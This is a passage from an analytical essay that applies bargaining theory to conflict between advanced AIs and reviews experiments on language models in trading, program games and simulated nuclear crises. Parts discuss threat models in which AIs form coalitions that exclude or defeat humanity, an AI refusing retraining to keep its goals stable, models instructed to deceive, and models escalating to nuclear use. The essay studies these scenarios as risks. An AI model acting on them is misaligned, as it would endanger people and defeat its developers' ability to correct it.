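Each AI can safely list a fallback that gives its rival no more than the rival would get by giving in completely. In the meeting example, the first assistant would add slot 3. That slot is worth 1 to the second employer, the same as slot 1, so the second assistant gains nothing by forcing the fallback instead of giving in. The second assistant can add slot 3 for the same reason, and the meeting takes place.

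According to the theorem, under certain assumptions, AIs that each pursue their own interests have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each side at least as much as it gets in the efficient outcome it likes least. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), a summary by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, applies this to mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they will avoid annihilation.

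The guarantee is much weaker for ordinary wars. When A and B can divide a prize however they like, the efficient outcome that A likes least gives A nothing. In the example from Fearon's model, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, so both expect more from fighting than the theorem guarantees.

The theorem also assumes that the AIs commit independently and can verify exactly how each other's programs would respond to other programs. Finally, it assumes that neither AI expects its rival to bargain harder just because the rival has been offered a fallback. DiGiovanni defends this last assumption by arguing that an AI can withdraw the fallback from any rival that bargains harder because of it, which removes the rival's reason to do so.

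This defense may fail if rivals respond to cruder information. For example, a rival might ignore the conditions attached to fallbacks and demand more from every AI that accepts them. DiGiovanni also reports that the published program offers its fallback too freely, which invites exploitation, though this may be easy to fix. Unpublished work suggests that the argument holds even if the AIs don't commit independently, but DiGiovanni says this still needs checking.

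### When a softer clash leads to harder demands

A safe Pareto improvement makes both sides better off if their demands stay the same. But an AI may demand more if it expects a clash to be less destructive. Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured people take less care.

If each AI in the 40–60 example thought the other would demand 40% with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, demanding 60% would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. That is less than the certain 0.40 from demanding 40%, so both would demand 40% and there would be no war.

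Now suppose they agree on a fallback that leaves each with 0.15 after a clash. Demanding 60% becomes worth 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.42, so both demand 60%. They clash, and the agreement leaves both worse off, with 0.15 each instead of 0.40.

| Chance the other demands 40%, as each sees it | What each gets from a clash | Value of demanding 60% | What both demand | What each actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
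| 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.465 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 60% | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 60% | 0.40 |

The fallback helps when the belief is 0.7, because the AIs would have clashed anyway, but at 0.6 it causes the clash. The last row uses 0.40, the payoff from giving in, which is the minimum that DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem would guarantee here. Both AIs still raise their demands, but neither ends up with less than it would have had without the fallback. A fallback that removes only part of the damage can therefore be more dangerous than one that removes nearly all of it.

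AIs that foresee this problem may refuse to agree to a fallback unless their rivals limit their demands. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires an AI to make the same demand it would make if its rival had not accepted the fallback. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demand it would make if it had known in advance that its rival would not accept.

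The 40–60 example shows why the difference matters. The AIs choose their demands without seeing each other's programs, so neither demand depends on whether the other has accepted the fallback. They satisfy participation independence but still clash. If A had known that B would not accept, A would have expected a clash to yield nothing and would have demanded 40%. Foreknowledge independence would therefore have prevented the clash. But that condition is harder to verify, because B would have to find out what A would have demanded under different beliefs. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which condition AIs would need.

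The order in which an AI makes its commitments could also matter. If it adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands, it cares about threats to that goal and has no reason to make reckless demands. If it sets its demands first, expecting others to later threaten only the surrogate goal, it may demand more because it doesn't yet care about anything they would threaten.

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but worries that earlier decisions could stop them from doing so. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception that would let the AI adopt one if it could no longer consult humans.

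## Which assumptions of the theory may fail for AI?

Fearon wrote about governments, and the assumptions behind the bargaining range fit most of them fairly well. Few leaders like gambling with their countries, and few would accept losses just to harm a rival. A country that signs a treaty is usually still the same country when it has to carry the treaty out. An AI might differ in any of these respects, because its preferences come from a training process and its developers can copy or retrain it.

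### Attitudes to risk

Suppose two risk-acceptant AIs dispute a prize worth 1, and each values a share x at x², as in the earlier example. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.05 in utility by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.45 to each. An AI will accept a guaranteed share only if x² is at least 0.45, which means a share of at least about 0.67. Two such shares add up to about 1.34, which is more than the whole prize, so no division is acceptable to both.

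AIs with other attitudes to risk could settle the same dispute:

| Value of a share x | Smallest certain share each accepts | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| √x (risk-averse) | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| x (risk-neutral) | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| x² (risk-acceptant) | 0.67 | None |

A fair lottery for the whole prize would give each risk-acceptant AI 0.5 on average, which is still better than war, but as with Powell's lottery, something would have to stop the loser from fighting. Risk-neutral AIs need less enforcement, because once each holds half the prize, neither gains by attacking (war is worth 0.45 and peace 0.5). Risk acceptance therefore makes war more likely and makes peace depend entirely on binding commitments.

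Whether AIs would have this taste depends on their goals. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argues that an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, would compare what it expects from cooperation with what it expects from successful and failed aggression. An AI with demands that others can easily satisfy has little to gain from attacking.

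In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for all the copies it wants, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If it wants enough copies to fill the universe, it prefers the gamble. An AI that wanted far more copies than the universe could hold might stake everything on discovering physics that would give it access to more resources. It would then want resources mainly for experiments, and doubling its resources might not double its chance of a discovery, so it too could be risk-averse. Salamon suggests that most AI goals may have diminishing returns to resources. If so, AIs would be easier to bargain with than the risk-neutral parties in Fearon's example.

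*Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence might have a great many preferences, some of which no amount of resources would satisfy. It would then prefer to share the universe with as few other superintelligences as possible. If its utility rises in proportion to its share, it is risk-neutral rather than risk-acceptant, and the bargaining range is still as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. But those losses could be tiny compared with a whole universe if the war damaged only a small part of it. AIs that were unsure of each other's strength could easily fail to find a deal within such a narrow range.

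Goals with a threshold are more dangerous. Dai's paperclip AI, which gets nothing unless at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, would rather fight, however small its chance of winning, than accept half the universe.

### Spite and unforgivingness

The simple version of Fearon's model also assumes that each side cares only about its own share and its own losses. Clifton uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for attitudes that shrink the range of outcomes an agent prefers to fighting, such as risk-seeking and spite (a desire for others to do badly).

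In the example used earlier, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and war costs A 0.1 and B 0.15. Now suppose that each side's utility is its own payoff minus s times the other side's payoff, so that a larger s means more spite. War is worth 0.5 − 0.25s to A, and a peaceful share x is worth x − s(1 − x). Comparing the two, and doing the same for B, shows that both prefer peace if

(0.5 + 0.75s) / (1 + s) < x < (0.75 + 0.5s) / (1 + s)

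| Spite (s) | Least A accepts | Most B lets A have | Width of bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | None |

Let s be the weight each AI gives to its rival's losses relative to its own gains. When s is 1, any outcome that is better for one AI is worse for the other, so they have nothing to bargain over. When s is above 1, even a binding lottery for the prize would leave at least one of them worse off than war. The ability to make binding commitments therefore can't prevent war between these AIs, though it can between risk-acceptant ones.

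An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

Clifton considers extreme spite and unforgivingness quite unlikely, but milder forms still increase the risk of conflict from private information, commitment problems and miscoordination. Training could produce them by rewarding AIs for doing better than their opponents. Suppose two AIs have 10 points each, and one can give up 1 point to make the other lose 3. It would finish with 9 points to its rival's 7. Training would encourage this sacrifice if it rewarded finishing ahead, but discourage it if it rewarded the number of points. The pressure is weaker in a large group, since an AI that made the same sacrifice to harm one of 99 rivals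 would overtake that rival but fall behind the other 98. Biologists have studied similar pressures as a possible explanation for how spite evolved.

AIs could also acquire these preferences by learning from people. Someone who is angry or biased may bargain more aggressively than they would endorse on reflection, and an AI that learns from their behavior may not correct for this.

### Who are the parties?

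In Fearon's model, each state is a single actor with fixed preferences, but an AI can run as thousands of copies. If the copies all want the same outcome in the world, they are in effect one party and have nothing to fight over. If each wants resources or survival for itself, they are thousands of parties, and an agreement with one may not bind the rest.

Copying could also lower the costs of war. An AI with a copy stored safely elsewhere would lose only machines in a defeat, whereas a government may lose its leaders. If this cut the two sides' costs from 0.1 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.03, the bargaining range would narrow from 0.25 to 0.05.

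A party's goals can change before it has to keep a promise. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the type shift problem. They write about the United States, where new officials may replace those who made a promise, or power may change what the same officials want. Developers can change an AI's goals much faster by retraining it. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A rival would therefore have to check that nobody had altered the AI since the last inspection. The possibility of retraining makes long-term promises less credible and so makes war more likely. But it can also favor peace, because a declining party has less reason to attack an aggressive AI if its developers may soon correct it.

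Many AIs will bargain on behalf of people, which raises what economists call the principal-agent problem. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes this as the mismatch of interests that may arise when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal. If A and B in the original example are human organizations, and each uses an AI negotiator that gives the organization's war losses only half their proper weight, the AIs will count those losses as 0.05 and 0.075, which halves the width of the bargaining range. An AI could also represent people better than a human leader who stands to gain personally from war, which would make peace easier.

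Even a loyal AI might start a war that its principals would not have wanted. A series of posts from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes several ways this could happen. For example, the AI might be bad at cooperating or misunderstand its overseers' preferences about cooperation.

Outsiders may not know who an AI's principal is. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government that reasons this way might respond to a company's breakthrough as though a rival government had made it. It might also doubt promises from the company, which can't bind the rival government, or from that government, which may not control the company.

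### Why the ability to fight may come first

Clifton worried that early AIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they could inspect their rivals or redesign themselves. It is reasonable to expect this order because an AI can prepare an attack alone, and the attack needs to exploit only one weakness. To prove its peaceful intentions, an AI also needs a rival that can understand the proof and trust the equipment that produced it.

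Developers may also create dangerous abilities without trying. Patell and Guest expect that abilities useful for dominating other countries, such as designing new weapons, could emerge as AI becomes more capable in general. No one yet knows how to make an AI reliably refuse to use them. One proposed remedy is to build chips that enforce limits on the AI they run, but its supporters think they might take several years to develop.

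Clifton points out that perfect disclosure and commitment might eliminate the wars Fearon described, but small improvements might make them more common. An AI whose threats become more believable has more reason to make threats, and it may have to carry some of them out.

### How quickly could power shift?

The faster AI improves, the less time rivals have to develop ways of trusting each other. In late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it said it would not be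 surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce this result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

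1. A model's abilities depend on both better methods and the amount of computing used in training. If better methods alone explain the doubling, methods must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work has sped up, the work must be going about 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of the first figure.
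3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times.

Anthropic employees have informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Under Powell's condition for preventive war, if war destroys 20% of everything, it follows when one side's chance of winning changes by more than 0.25 between rounds of bargaining. Suppose that two AIs renegotiate once a year and that A's chance of winning has been rising by 0.15 a year. If that rate doubles, the change per round becomes 0.30 and B attacks. If they renegotiated every six months, the change per round would be 0.15 again. AIs could renegotiate much more often than governments do, so steady growth might be less dangerous than a sudden breakthrough between rounds.

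METR's estimate compares Anthropic's progress with its own past, so it does not directly measure a shift in power between rivals. Progress that is equally fast everywhere need not change the balance between them. The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. A benchmark score also does not translate into a chance of winning a war. However, the assessment does show that one developer's rate of progress can change substantially within about a year.

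Rivals may also find it hard to see such a change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Faster progress could therefore worsen both the private information problem and the commitment problem.

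METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of limited disclosure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. This resembles the secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed, except that readers have to trust METR's judgment.

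### Can a state near a decisive advantage promise restraint?

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if rivals feared that AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way everywhere indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared for its survival might start a preventive war anyway. The United States could therefore benefit from showing that it would not abuse its power.

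The usual costly signals work badly here. Suppose each side would lose 10 units of value in a preventive war, and dominating the rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained United States would give up 5 to send a signal that prevents the war. An aggressive one would be even more willing to do so, since avoiding the war would also let it gain 100 later. The rival would see the same signal in both cases and learn nothing from it.

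A penalty for breaking the promise could work, but in this example it would have to be at least 100. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a country that had become so powerful.

They also consider making abuse physically difficult. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Two superintelligences could likewise each place computers within the other's reach. But the stronger side might take its computers back by force, or grow so much that losing them no longer mattered.

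Another proposal is to build weapons that work only in response to an attack. The owner might try to fake an attack to activate such a weapon. A weapon that shuts down outside a certain area would be harder to fool, because it has to detect only its own location. In either case, the rival would also have to be sure that the owner had no secret weapons without these limits.

Patell and Guest are more optimistic when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would lose 50 if it were dominated and 10 if it went to war. It attacks if its expected loss from waiting is more than 10. It thinks there is an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50% chance that the United States would abuse it. The chance of domination is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32, for an expected loss of 16, so the rival attacks. If promises and safeguards reduced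 the chance of abuse from 50% to 30%, the expected loss would be 9.6 and the rival would wait. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, it would wait only if the chance of abuse were below 20%.

This kind of peace relies on uncertainty about which side will gain a decisive advantage. Superintelligences might be able to predict this accurately, in which case the weaker one would need much stronger guarantees.

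### Would capable AIs repair these failures?

An AI has reason to fix anything that prevents it from achieving its goals. If it is too opaque for others to trust, it could let them inspect a copy of itself or work with them to build a joint successor, as Clifton suggests. A single successor would also settle who the parties were. Risk-acceptant AIs would have reason to develop a binding lottery.

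This argument does not apply to every preference that makes conflict more likely. The same risk-acceptant AI would not want to become risk-averse, because it currently values half the prize at only 0.25. A very spiteful AI would not see its spite as a fault, and greater intelligence might only make it better at harming its rival. An AI with milder spite still loses something by fighting, so it would have reason to look for a deal.

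If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, they could develop ways of verifying promises sooner, though they could also develop new weapons sooner. A rising AI would have a reason to support the work on verification, since a credible promise could save it from a preventive attack. But that work might let rivals overtake it.

An AI could stop its goals from changing by refusing retraining and building only successors that would keep its promises. Patell and Guest discuss guaranteeing stable goals in AI systems that help develop later ones, but warn that this would be technically difficult and carry major risks. Developers may need to change an AI's goals to correct dangerous mistakes, and a method that prevents such changes could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

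Clifton therefore suggests that people fix some of these problems before AIs become so capable. Developers could look for training environments that reward spite and remove them, as long as this did not make their AIs less competitive. They could also write guidance for the people who oversee AIs on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage. The guidance would only need to keep early AIs from making catastrophic commitments before they or their overseers had learned how to bargain well, even if the theory of bargaining remained unsolved.

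## How do current AI systems bargain and handle crises?

Researchers cannot experiment on superintelligences, but they can test today's language models to see whether capable reasoners find peaceful deals without being told to look for them.

### Trading with private information

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with AI systems in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each other color. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to its owner and $0.90 to another player. If the two trade the blue chip for a green one, the owner gains $0.30 and the other player gains $0.40. Each player makes three offers, which the others can accept or refuse.

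The people played 144 games. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to Bayesian agents written for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the other players' possible values and rules out any that don't fit what those players accept or refuse. Each game included only one kind of player, so people never played with AIs.

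The researchers compared each group's total gain with the most it could have gained without leaving any player worse off. The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of this maximum, depending on the number of colors. With three colors, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45% across the versions of the game. Prompting the language models to compare several possible offers before choosing one did not help much.

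People and GPT-4o did about equally well but bargained differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other agents often refused.

A Bayesian agent makes the offer with the highest average gain, so it faces the same trade-off as A in Fearon's model. An offer that would gain it $3 and has an even chance of acceptance is worth $1.50 on average, which is more than a certain gain of $1. Hard bargaining worked well in this game partly because an agent whose offer was refused lost only a turn. If a refusal started a war that cost the agent $2, the same offer would be worth only 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $2 = $0.50 on average, less than the certain $1.

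### Programs that read each other

Program games require players to understand each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to read 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they had scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on programs that made random choices.

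The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. The programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each could read its opponent's code while it ran. Both models then saw what had happened and wrote new programs. Each pairing repeated this process ten times per run, for ten runs. The researchers told some models only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

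The main results are the models' scores, not how often they cooperated. All three types generally scored best against the models told not to deceive. The other two types exploited these models to some extent, but the deceptive models did not score much higher than their opponents. The researchers also calculated what would happen if types with above-average scores became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest type or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

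Cooperation was more fragile in a second game, in which players move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's color. In this game, the models told only to maximize their score took over whatever the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative strategies are harder to write for this game than for the prisoner's dilemma, where a simple program can copy the opponent's last move.

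These results are weaker evidence about transparency than the experiment's design suggests. The programs relied most on reading their opponents' code in the first round of programming and much less afterward, when the models could respond to earlier rounds. Repeated play can sustain cooperation even between players who can't read each other's code. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models would cooperate in a single dispute, where only transparency could help them.

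*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies strategies written in ordinary English. One player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split 60 units equally or take them all. The experiment used each of nine strategies for the deciding player against all nine, including itself. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what each strategy implied, so the experiment tests the strategies rather than the model's own inclination to share.

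The strategies shared in 55 of the 81 cases. One strategy always took everything, and only one of the other eight shared with it. Those eight took from one another in only ten cases, all because they treated generous players differently. Cooperation Coalition took from players it classed as too generous, because their generosity rewards takers. Chivalry took from anyone who would take from a player that always shares. The two therefore took from each other, although each shared with copies of itself.

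This is a small version of the clash Kokotajlo feared between AIs committed to different standards of fairness. In Glass's simulations of strategies spreading through a population, strong competition nearly eliminated either Cooperation Coalition or Chivalry, depending on how common each was at the start. Competition can therefore produce a shared standard, but two superintelligences that already held different standards would have no such process to settle their dispute.

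If two players will each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their strategies. Claude, as the referee, also had to choose between these outcomes, and it chose sharing. Two AIs without a referee would need their own way to reach the better outcome, such as the proofs that FairBots use.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis conceded nothing, unlike those in the trading game, which gave away too much. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

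On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced its own. It then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

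| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents made its already extreme choices worse.

The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude rarely bluffed by threatening more than it would do. Its actions fell short of its announcements 13% of the time at low levels of escalation and never at the highest levels. It more often went further than it had announced, and at middle levels 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents had access to this record but did not adjust to it.

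None of the models ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Threats seldom made an opponent back down. After one side made a nuclear-level move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of these games. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently when it has only a few turns left to avoid defeat.

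Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that the game's rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side escalated more gained territory, always at the other's expense. A game could end by conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or reaching the turn limit, but not by negotiated settlement, so Fearon's puzzle of why states fight when they could settle doesn't arise.

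The instructions also encouraged aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable and very willing to take risks, and some told the attacker that "this opportunity may not come again". In all the games about a shift in power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. This reasoning matches the theory of preventive war, but the models may have been following the instructions or repeating Cold War writing in their training data.

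### How much depends on the question?

Wargame studies from 2024 had also found that language models tended to escalate. Two later experiments suggest that the escalation rate depends heavily on how researchers set up the choice. In both, a model makes a single decision, whereas Payne had two models play out a crisis against each other.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They varied which country the model was advising and how they described the situation, and put each version to eight models five times. This produced 380,560 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising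 the United States. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found much higher rates of nuclear use in a simpler game. The model advises a nuclear power whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. A nuclear strike guarantees victory. The model is told that the leaders expect to win, and its instructions don't mention civilians or ethics. Nine models played three versions of this game in four languages, 30 times each.

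In one version, the model's side was already certain to win, so a strike was unnecessary. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 still launched a strike every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one 40% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. With Japanese prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched one. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned the harm a strike would do to people, which was not in the prompt.

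GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It almost never used nuclear weapons in the multiple-choice scenarios, often used them in the simulated crises, and always used them in Touchent's English version, so no single rate measures how warlike the model is in general.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a fixed list of answers can hide peaceful proposals. They repeated a small sample of the questions but let the models reject every listed answer and suggest another. On arms control, where the original choices were only to cooperate or not, the models did this in 14 of 24 cases, each time suggesting conditional cooperation. The models thus proposed the basic idea of a conditional commitment on their own, though they did not have to negotiate the terms or find a way to enforce them.

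### Threats and binding demands

In the surrogate-goal experiments mentioned earlier, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to a harmless threat exactly as they would to a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a harmful threat and a harmless one that would burden the threatener just as much.

Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Two other methods did much better. One was to train a model, GPT-3.5, on examples of the right response. The other divided the task into three steps, each with a separate prompt:

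1. Decide whether the message threatens only the surrogate goal.
2. If it does, rewrite it as the equivalent harmful threat.
3. Respond to the rewritten threat.

The model doesn't see the original message in the last step, so it can't tell that the threat is harmless and become less willing to give in. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior.

This experiment shows that developers can build one kind of safe Pareto improvement into a language model, at least approximately. It does not test whether models would think of the idea themselves or whether a rival would trust them to follow it.

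The crisis and program games also leave the danger of rash commitments largely untested. The announcements in Payne's game were not binding, and the models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment could replace their programs after ten rounds. A test of commitment races would let a model make a permanent demand before seeing its rival's move, and measure how often the model waited instead.

### From assigned roles to real goals

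Researchers gave all of these models their goals. A model playing a national leader loses nothing of its own if the country is destroyed. A superintelligence that wanted the disputed resources for itself would have reason both to avoid destroying them and to deceive its rivals. It might neither trade as generously as GPT-4o did nor escalate as constantly as the models did in the nuclear crises.

The experiments are better evidence about whether reasoning skill is enough to produce peace. In the crisis games, the models predicted their opponents' moves fairly well and discussed the danger of escalation, but often escalated anyway. Since the rules rewarded escalation, better reasoning could have made the models more aggressive. In bargaining theory, too, rational parties fight when they cannot make a lasting deal.

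A closer test of the theory would give the models a prize to divide and make fighting costly to both sides. Researchers could then vary whether promises were binding, as Quek did with human players. If the models still fought when they could make a binding deal that both preferred to war, the cause would be their reasoning, their preferences, or a failure to agree on which deal to make.

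## Would humans be left out of the bargains?

Superintelligences might settle every dispute among themselves peacefully and still give humans no part in the settlements, as Yudkowsky expects. Spelled out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Humans cannot check whether an AI's commitments are real.
2. Humans cannot make commitments that an AI could check.
3. Everyone who joins a deal takes a share of the prize, so AIs that already trust each other would lose by letting humans in.

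### The case for exclusion

Yudkowsky debated this on Twitter with Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer website Quora. D'Angelo asked for the best arguments against a future in which strong AI is widely available and a balance of power among the AIs keeps the law in force. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences able to verify each other's reasoning, or to build AIs they all trusted, would form "a natural coalition that excludes mammals", so humans would be left out of the balance of power.

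D'Angelo compared the AIs to lawyers. Prosecutors and defense lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the people they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers could not easily exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said that nobody knows how to build an AI with such scruples, and that a coalition of AIs without scruples would gain nothing by protecting people.

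Thane Ruthenis's 2023 essay on why AIs would ally against humans reaches the same conclusion without relying on code inspection. Ruthenis argues that powerful parties exclude weak ones because they communicate faster and more richly with each other. In the essay's example, a member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two rival industrial nations off against each other by offering to guide one to valuable resources in return for protection. The two nations hate each other, but their representatives meet far more often than either meets the tribe. At one meeting, the favored nation hints at the tribe's offer to win a point on another matter. The second nation becomes suspicious, so the tribe's offer loses some of its value. Once both nations know about the scheme, the second offers the first a better deal than the tribe could, and they exploit the tribe together.

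This argument assumes that AIs can talk to each other freely. One reader objected that companies can run an AI as a series of short, separate tasks. A copy that checks a patient's treatment plan and then loses its memory of it has little chance to conspire with anyone. But this arrangement protects people only while they control how AIs run and can do without AIs that remember their work.

### What a very weak party could expect

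Even if all three premises are true, humans might still get something. In Fearon's model, a weak party can always offer to spare its opponent the cost of a fight. Suppose a coalition of AIs would defeat humanity with probability 99%, and war would cost the AIs 0.1% of the prize and humans 0.9%. War is then worth 99% − 0.1% = 98.9% of the prize to the AIs and 1% − 0.9% = 0.1% to humans, so both sides would prefer any settlement that leaves humans between 0.1% and 1.1% of the prize to war.

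With the same costs, the range depends on the AIs' chance of winning as follows:

| AIs' chance of winning | War value to AIs | War value to humans | Human shares that avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.899 | 0.091 | 9.1% to 10.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.989 | 0.001 | 0.1% to 1.1% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | −0.008 | 0% to 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.999 | −0.009 | 0% to 0.1% |

In the last two rows, humans would rather give up everything than fight. If the AIs could make a final offer, they would leave humans 0.1% in the second row and nothing in the last two.

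A small share of a large enough prize could still be valuable. For example, 0.1% of the Earth's land is about 150,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Bangladesh, and 0.1% of a galaxy of 100 billion stars is 100 million stars.

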